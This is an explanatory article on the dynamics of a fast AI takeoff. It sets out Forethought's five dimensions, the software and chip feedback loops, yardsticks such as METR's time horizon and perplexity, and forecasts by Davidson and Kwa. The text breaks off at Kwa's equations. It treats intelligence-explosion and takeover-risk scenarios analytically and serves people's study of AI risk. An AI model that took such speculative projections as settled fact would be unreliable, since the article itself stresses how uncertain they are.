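# Five Dimensions of a Fast AI Takeoff: Suddenness, Initial Speed-up, Acceleration, Peak Growth Rate and Plateau

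## The five questions about the shift to AI-driven progress

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability at research, including research on AI itself, to far beyond it. For most of the field's history, people have done the work of improving AI by writing the training software, running the experiments, designing the chips and building the factories that make them. If AI systems take over that work, every improvement in AI also improves the workforce that produces the next one, and the pace of progress could change a great deal.

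AI systems have already begun to take over software work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, however, and a broader measure is lower. AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work on their own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026, and 26% by August.

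### Good's argument

The idea that this shift might be self-reinforcing is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

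In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the argument implicitly relies on repetition, in which one AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The argument does not specify how long each round takes or how much better each system is than the last. Two people could accept every step of it and still disagree about whether the explosion lasts a month or half a century. Older debates tended to reduce that disagreement to the single question of whether takeoff would be "fast" or "slow".

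### The curve

In March 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a group of short notes that split the question into parts. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill developed the ideas. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (Forethought, 2025) starts from a graph of AI capability over time. At first, human effort drives progress. AI then automates more and more of the work until it does almost all of it. The curve is continuous, so there is no single day on which AI takes over the work. Forethought dates the start and end of the transition by comparing how strongly progress responds to extra AI workers and to extra human workers, using cut-off points that it calls arbitrary.

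Forethought then asks five things about the curve:

1. Suddenness: how many months or years does the change from human-driven to AI-driven progress take?
2. Initial speed-up: how much faster is AI-driven progress at its start than human-driven progress was at its end?
3. Acceleration: does AI-driven progress keep getting faster once the transition is over?
4. Peak growth rate: how fast could AI progress eventually become?
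5. Plateau: how far can AI progress go before it hits effective physical limits?

Suddenness and initial speed-up concern the transition itself. Acceleration, peak growth rate and plateau concern the era that follows.

The five dimensions need not rise and fall together, as the example of a rowing boat with an outboard motor shows. Distance from the shore stands for AI capability, and speed for the pace of progress. In the first case, someone rowing at 4 km/h starts the motor, which catches on the first pull, takes the boat to 12 km/h and holds it there until the fuel runs out 60 km later. The changeover is sudden and the initial speed-up threefold, but the boat never accelerates after that, so its peak speed is also 12 km/h. In the second case, a different motor splutters for half an hour while the rower keeps rowing, and at first it manages only 5 km/h. It then picks up speed to 40 km/h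 and runs out of fuel after 10 km. This changeover is slow and the initial speed-up small, but the boat reaches more than three times the first boat's top speed, and it stops 50 km short of where the first boat stopped.

Forethought presents its answers to the five questions as rough research notes, shared for feedback, and says it is less confident than usual in their methods and conclusions. Its estimates also leave out regulation, conflict, cultural resistance and anything else people might do to slow AI down, so they describe only what the technology might permit without such obstacles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) accepts that the true likelihood of acceleration is lower than its estimates for this reason. The omission matters more now than it did in 2025, because Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at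 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, want policymakers to consider limits on how far AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would cap the peak growth rate, whatever the physical ceiling.

### Measuring growth

AI capability has no natural unit, so much of the discussion uses a stand-in called effective compute. Compute is computing power, the arithmetic that chips perform to train or run an AI system. Software, in this literature, means every other source of progress: algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the tools that engineers build around a model. Better software gets the same capability out of less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives the usual definition:

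effective compute = efficiency gain from software × training compute

Suppose a new training method achieves the same result as the old one with a quarter of the compute. A company that adopts it and also doubles its training compute has eight times as much effective compute as before.

Since the two parts multiply, so do their growth rates. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, which they get from 4.2-fold annual growth in compute and threefold annual improvement in algorithms. (The exact product is 12.6. Rounding of this sort is common in the notes.)

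An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred, and twelve are a factor of a trillion. Researchers also describe growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, so a quantity that grows tenfold a year doubles roughly every three and a half months.

The same growth rate can look quite different in different units. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That equals 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 5), or 2.32 doublings a year (the base-2 logarithm of 5), which is one doubling every 5.2 months. Chip performance per dollar has improved much more slowly, by 49% a year since 2023, which equals 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

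All of these are rates at a given moment. Acceleration concerns whether the rate itself changes, and there are three basic patterns. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, and in super-exponential growth the percentage itself keeps rising. In the table, every quantity starts at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on |
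|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

After one year, the linear, exponential and super-exponential quantities are indistinguishable. In the fifth year, they grow by 20%, 100% and 500% respectively. Doubling times lengthen under linear growth, stay fixed under exponential growth and shrink under super-exponential growth.

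World population is a historical case of the last pattern. In the rounded figures that Davidson and colleagues use, the number of people doubled from 200 million to 400 million over the first 1,100 years of the common era. The next doubling took 660 years, and the ones after it took 140, 60 and 40. Each doubling added twice as many people as the one before and still took less time. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to population growth itself, which meant more farmers and also more people thinking up better ways to farm. They add that growth of this kind always ends, and that in practice it is one stretch of an S-shaped curve that flattens as the system nears some limit. Population growth has since slowed.

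Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate rises over time, even if that rate is low. A quantity that grows by 1% one year, 1.1% the next and 1.2% the year after is growing super-exponentially for as long as the pattern lasts. A quantity that doubles every week for a year grows much faster, but only exponentially, because its growth rate is constant.

Each big advance in language models, such as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4, has so far required multiplying inputs many times over. Exponential growth in inputs has therefore produced steady progress, with advances of similar size arriving at similar intervals. Davidson and colleagues define accelerating progress as advances that arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. If the historical pattern holds, that would require super-exponential growth in inputs.

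### Three feedback loops

According to the notes, such growth would come from feedback loops, in which better AI improves something that goes into making AI, which yields better AI again. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and colleagues, distinguishes three such loops by what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI improves software, including algorithms and data. The main example is the automation of all research and engineering at a company like OpenAI. AI systems find a better training method, the company uses it to train a stronger model, and copies of that model look for the next improvement. The company can repeat this loop without buying new chips.

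In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by taking over the intellectual work of research at semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Better chips let the same number of factories produce more computing power. AI companies can use the extra power to train more capable systems or run more copies of existing ones. Either way, more research labour is available to design the next chips.

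The chip production loop raises the quantity of chips and involves physical work. Robots would mine and transport raw materials, then build and run chip factories. More factories would make more chips for training better AI, and that AI would design better robots to build still more factories.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software work first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies already hold detailed records of how their own staff do it. Chip research is also mostly intellectual work, but much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice at firms outside the AI industry, and testing ideas requires physical experiments. Automating chip production requires advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly. The feedback loops also take different amounts of time, from months or less for software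 to years for new factories.

The authors expect the earlier loops to keep running as the later ones start, so they distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

The authors call the choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary, and they show how the loops could be divided further. For instance, a new chip design can often go straight into production, while a new ASML machine is no use until engineers have built it and installed it in a factory, so one could treat the two as separate loops. Chan and colleagues use only two categories, software and hardware. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop, in which AI raises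 economic output and the extra output pays for more research.

The single smooth curve is a simplification when there are several loops. Forethought expects a number of gradual transitions, as AI takes over different kinds of work at different times. The five questions can therefore have different answers for software and chip factories. For example, AI might take over software research within a year, while people continue to build factories for another decade.

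A feedback loop also doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. If each improvement makes the next one too much harder to find, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows down again. Writers disagree about whether a jump alone counts as an "intelligence explosion", Good's term. Davidson and colleagues set no minimum speed and would include a large one-off speed-up with no further acceleration. Chan and colleagues reserve the term for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

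## What counts as progress: the yardsticks behind the curve

All five factors are features of a curve, and the curve's shape depends on what its vertical axis measures. Researchers have used at least seven yardsticks for AI's inputs or outputs, including effective compute.

| Yardstick | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Computing power multiplied by software efficiency | What a model can do with it |
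| Years of progress | How long the same advance would have taken at an earlier pace | How large or useful the advance is |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Skills outside the task set, and work that is hard to score |
| Benchmark index | Results on many tests, combined into one score | Abilities that the tests do not cover |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text after the first stage of training | Everything the model gains from later training |
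| Physical technology | The pace of improvement in chips, batteries, materials and the like | Advances in AI that have not yet reached laboratories and factories |
| Economic output | The value of what the economy produces | Inventions that matter far more than their price suggests |

### How the scale changes the shape

A one-degree rise in temperature is the same size at 5°C as at 50°C. AI capability has no such constant unit, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. One more point on a test may reflect a large gain in capability or almost none, so phrases such as "a big leap" and "hitting the wall" can reflect the test more than the model.

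Ord uses chess ratings as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The statistical model behind Elo ratings assigns every player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted by some constants. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. A chess program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Some papers have reported that chess AI improves only linearly, but the same games would equally support the claim that it improves exponentially.

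The choice of scale can even determine whether progress counts as accelerating. In this invented example, A is some measure of AI and B is its base-10 logarithm.

| Year | A | A compared with the year before | B | B compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 times | 3 | 3 times |
| 2 | 1 million | 1,000 times | 6 | 2 times |
| 3 | 10 billion | 10,000 times | 10 | 1.67 times |
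| 4 | 1,000 trillion | 100,000 times | 15 | 1.5 times |

Both columns describe the same AI systems. A grows super-exponentially because its annual multiple keeps rising, while B grows more slowly than an exponential because its annual multiple keeps falling.

Some features of the curve do survive the change of scale. The pace of B equals the pace of A multiplied by k/A, where k is a constant:

dB/dt = (k/A) × dA/dt

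If AI takes over research abruptly, A has the same value just before and just after the handover, so the factor k/A cancels out of the ratio between the new pace and the old one. A threefold initial speed-up in A is therefore also a threefold speed-up in B. If the transition lasts several years, A rises during it, and the size of the speed-up again depends on the scale used.

Singular growth, in which a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model, is also still singular when measured by the quantity's logarithm, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does, and similar measures have the same threshold for singular growth.

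Many measures of AI are not similar in this sense. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 4% of its working hours, and engineers reduce that figure by one percentage point each year. The average time between mistakes rises from 25 hours to 33, 50 and then 100, and in the fourth year it becomes infinite. Over the same four years, the share of hours without a mistake rises from 96% to 100%, which is impressive but not an explosion. Ord calls an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics.

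### METR's time horizon

Ord thinks the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). The researchers time people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fit an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

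For several years, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole record and 130.8 days for the period since 2023. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

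This is acceleration when measured in human working time, but AI research has not necessarily sped up by the same amount. In the example of the falling error rate, the 50% horizon's doubling time shrinks even though engineers remove the same number of mistakes every year. If a mistake is equally likely in every hour and ruins the task, the horizon is about 0.69 times the average time between mistakes, so it rises from 17 hours to 23, 35, 69 and then infinity.

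The real scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This could have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it cannot easily explain the recent pace, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

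The recent speed-up may also be a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. AI companies have recently expanded this stage from a small base. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown so far. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the speed-up as only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after full automation. He argues that part of it came from reinforcement learning making gains easier to find, with no increase in research effort.

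The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

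Estimates of individual models' horizons became especially uncertain once models could do most of the tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few very long tasks at the time, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would need. Adding harder tasks has made it possible to measure longer horizons, but timing people on tasks that last for days is slow and expensive.

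Work that depends on judgement is harder still to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can check most coding and mathematics, so such work suits both reinforcement learning and benchmarks. The time horizon therefore relies heavily on the kind of work where training has helped most. AI research also involves choosing a direction, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

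Even an infinite horizon would only mean that a model could do tasks of the benchmark's kind perfectly, however long they were. Ord notes that such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and that another system might do harder tasks with much less compute. Unlimited effective compute likewise might not help much in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the output.

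### Benchmark indices and perplexity

A single benchmark has a maximum score of 100%, so its curve must flatten as scores approach the top. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the leading models have little left to gain. An index avoids this by linking many tests of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses a statistical technique called item response theory to place models and tests on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. A model's expected score on a test depends on how far its capability is above or below the test's difficulty.

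Like Elo, this scale is logarithmic in the odds of success, so steady gains in points correspond to exponential gains in the odds. The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on Epoch's index. The index measures only the abilities its tests cover. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

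Perplexity is a much simpler measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record and proposed that AI companies use the measure to agree on limits. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A drop of less than a quarter in the loss therefore accompanied an enormous change in what the models could do.

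Perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit on AI progress. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

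| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.5 is the best by perplexity but the second worst by the index. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a graph of perplexity would also show little progress at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. Most of the improvement in those years came from later stages of training.

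Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress the measure leaves out. He fitted a model to 19 reasoning systems with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among systems with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best such systems gained overall. It is unclear whether the same holds for the leading closed models. Companies could also manipulate the measure. Ivanov points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was.

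Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

### The pace that "times faster" refers to

A claim that AI progress will become "three times faster" needs a baseline. Forethought's notes use the pace of the years up to early 2025, when effective compute grew about tenfold a year. The multiple applies to orders of magnitude, so twice that pace means a hundredfold gain in a year, and ten times that pace means a tenfold gain about every five weeks.

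Later estimates attribute more of the progress to software. Forethought assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year, whereas Ho and colleagues put the improvement at about sixfold. A sixfold improvement, combined with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute, would make effective compute grow thirtyfold a year, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. But the training compute of the best models has not always grown that fast. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If training compute stays flat, a sixfold improvement in algorithms amounts to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. The old figure of one order of magnitude lies between these two cases and remains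 a reasonable round number.

Software efficiency is also difficult to separate from compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how companies likely measure efficiency gains. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms are about three times as efficient. But some algorithms help more in larger training runs, so the measured gain might be smaller if the company tested the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations. The old algorithms might then need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few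 months.

The choice of baseline years can matter more than any of this. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, the horizon is growing 1.9 times as fast as over the long run, 1.7 times as fast as in 2024 and only 1.2 times as fast as in 2025.

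METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, using the pace of progress between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline. Its central estimate was that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as then, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI was already helping with research during part of the baseline period, so this is not a comparison with unaided human work. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

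Once the baseline is fixed, years of progress have an advantage over the other measures because they give the same result on a linear or logarithmic scale. Ord describes a case in which automation turns the human-only curve A(t) into A(10t), so that each year brings a decade of human-only progress. The logarithm of A also moves along its human-only curve ten times as fast, so the rate is "ten years per year" on either scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of unit in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

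The difficulty is knowing what people would have achieved without AI. Estimating this is fairly easy for the next year or two but close to guesswork for the next century. Human-driven progress also relied on growing numbers of researchers and chips, so the baseline has to include an assumption about whether that growth would have continued.

### Physical technology and economic output

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to measure takeoff by progress in fields outside AI. She thinks the usual labels for the start and end of a takeoff, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, are too vague to settle disagreements. Her baseline is the average pace of discovery and improvement over the past 20 years in fields such as computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of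 progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists.

On the fast view, AI first spends some months improving itself, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months, weeks or even days, it creates things that would have taken people centuries to develop, such as molecular nanotechnology, which builds objects at the scale of molecules. On the slow view, AI cannot improve so quickly until it has also automated the physical side of its own production. Growth is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to prevent a slowdown.

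This yardstick makes the consequences of the disagreement easier to see. If a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. The choice of yardstick also affects suddenness. In Cotra's fast scenario, a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while a graph of physical technology would stay almost flat and then shoot up.

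Economic output is the main alternative among measures of real-world effects, and Paul Christiano used it in his 2018 test of takeoff speed. Cotra considers it important but says it adds complications. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects more strongly that real GDP could even grow more slowly after full automation, while production exploded in every ordinary sense. One reason is that the statistics weight goods by what people spend on them, so anything that becomes almost free counts for almost nothing. A hundredfold rise in output also wouldn't show whether AI could build a dangerous biological weapon or whether people had settled other star systems.

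Epoch AI also doubts that an abundance of AI researchers would quickly transform the physical world. It considers very rapid improvement in AI systems quite plausible once they have automated AI research. But Cotra and others conclude that radical technologies would follow within a year or two, which assumes that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle. Epoch AI replies that the time needed depends on how hard each technology is to develop, and that hardly anyone has tried to estimate this. Technologies differ greatly in difficulty, as axes and nuclear weapons do, so an average across many fields might be a poor guide to any one of them.

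As a remedy, it proposes choosing one technology, defining it precisely, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimating the time and resources they would need to develop it. Researchers need not predict what a superintelligence would do, because if a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems could not, researchers could then debate which extra abilities would make the difference.

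Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt to do this, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. That would be very fast by historical standards, but solar power already exists. Inventing a new technology might require long series of experiments, and Binder's result gives little idea of how long those would take.

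## Suddenness: how long the shift from human to AI research takes

Forethought thinks the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anything from months to decades. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about AI itself, but the length also depends on how one defines the start and end of the shift.

### The start and end of the transition

Forethought defines the start and end of the transition by elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose a company's research goes 0.4% faster with 1% more human researchers, and 0.1% faster with 1% more AI workers. The elasticity of progress is then 0.4 for human labour and 0.1 for AI labour, so the ratio of AI to human elasticity is 1/4. The transition starts when this ratio first exceeds 1/10 and ends when it exceeds 9/10. Each feedback loop has its own ratio, and therefore its own transition.

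A simple model turns these cut-offs into shares of the work. (The calculation is not Forethought's.) Suppose AI does a share f of all research tasks and people do the rest. Suppose also that the elasticity of progress to each kind of labour is proportional to the share of tasks it does. Then:

AI elasticity ÷ human elasticity = f / (1 − f)

The ratio reaches 1/10 when f is 1/11, or about 9% of tasks, and 9/10 when f is 9/19, or about 47%. Taken literally, this means the transition ends while people still do more than half of the tasks, and while adding 1% more people would still help slightly more than adding 1% more AI workers. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of Forethought's note, in which AI ends up doing "almost all the work". Forethought may have meant that AI's elasticity reaches nine-tenths of the two elasticities combined. That is a ratio of 9, which would put the end of the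 transition at 90% of tasks and fit the description much better.

The definition also has a problem if every task is essential and AI finishes its share almost instantly. The speed of progress then depends only on how fast people do the remaining tasks, and extra AI workers add nothing. The elasticity to AI labour is zero even if AI does 99% of the tasks, so by this definition the transition never starts. The share of tasks that AI can do is a steadier measure, and the main forecasts use it.

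### What stretches the transition

Every feedback loop has a built-in delay. A better training method, for example, makes AI no more capable until a company has trained a new model with it. Forethought's estimates of the delays are rough:

| Loop | Main delay | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new leading model | About three months, and much less for fine-tuning |
| Chip technology | Bringing a new design or process into factories and printing a stock of chips | Many months |
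| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |

These delays set a minimum length for the transition. If AI needed four new generations of models to go from doing 9% of software research to 90%, and each took three months to train, the transition would last at least a year, however good the ideas were. The delays reflect current practice, and better AI might shorten them.

The other cause of delay is that AI takes over tasks one after another. Forethought expects this to take longer when the tasks are varied, when nobody has recorded how people do them, and when each attempt takes a long time. An AI system can practise fixing a program many times in an hour and see at once whether the program runs, but it can't practise installing factory equipment that way. The shift should therefore be most sudden in the software loop, then in chip technology, then in chip production, which is also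 the order in which AI is likely to take them over.

A fast software loop could upset this order. Suppose AI would take over chip research tasks gradually between 2030 and 2040 at the present pace of progress. If AI-driven software research delivered those ten years of improvement in one, AI would become able to do all the tasks within a year. Engineers would see a long period with little automation and then an abrupt change, even though the tasks had become no easier. More capable AI might also cut the time it takes to print chips. How much faster the shift becomes depends on what was holding automation back. Better software fixes a lack of ability straight away, but AI may still have to wait for data that only factories can supply.

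### Davidson's forecast of 2023

The most detailed early forecast centres on the same mechanism. Tom Davidson, who later helped develop Forethought's five questions, wrote it in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and discussed its lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He asked how many years would pass between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate all of them.

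Davidson counted as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, and he weighted these tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the tasks. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% might reflect one isolated success, such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

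He then estimated the length of takeoff by dividing the gap in effective compute between the 20% and 100% systems, measured in orders of magnitude, by how fast effective compute grows. His best guess was that the 100% system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, or four orders of magnitude more, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. In a rough calculation without any help from AI, effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasted eight years. A fuller simulation that included more of the obstacles to human investment gave 12 years without AI's help with the research and five years with it. When Davidson ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs, the median was about three years.

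He adjusted these results by eye to get his own probabilities, all on the condition that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

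Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, and therefore to start its transition earlier. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, it would already be doing a larger share of AI research, and AI would be improving faster as a result. This is why the whole economy goes through its transition faster than AI research does. Chip factories could likewise benefit from a head start in software.

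Davidson said that his probabilities were not robust and were still changing a good deal. They depended heavily on how hard he thought it would be to build AI that could do everything. His median estimate was that this would take 10^36 training operations with 2020 algorithms. If he had used 10^31 instead, his probability of a takeoff in under a year would have risen from about 25% to about 40%.

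The main disagreement is over how much more training compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of human cognitive tasks to doing all of them. One argument for a small gap is based on chimpanzees, which perhaps couldn't do even 20% of these tasks if evolution had shaped them for it. The human brain has only about three times as many connections as theirs. Training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes roughly ten times the compute, so that might be enough to close the gap. A second argument is that jobs are hard to automate in part, because their tasks depend on one another and firms usually need decades to reorganise work around a new machine. If AI improves too quickly for firms to do that, a system that can usefully do a fifth of a job may arrive only shortly before one that can do all of it.

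However, AI is much better at some tasks than others, with an advantage where data is plentiful, memory helps, or answers are easy to check. Davidson observed that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating the rest. AI might likewise automate more than 20% of cognitive tasks with methods that don't lead to automating all of them. The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out this unevenness because it treats intelligence as a single scale.

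Davidson measures what AI could do, and actual use may lag behind. He guessed that the economy would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of its tasks to over 95%, even if AI gained the ability to do them in three. He expected a much smaller delay in AI research, where companies have strong reasons to use their own systems and regulation is lighter.

### METR's eight-parameter model

A newer forecast covers AI research alone. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He was simplifying the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of these controls whether METR's time horizon grows super-exponentially, and changing it could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considered the time horizon too poorly defined to settle such a parameter, so he left it out. His own model has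 eight parameters and two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

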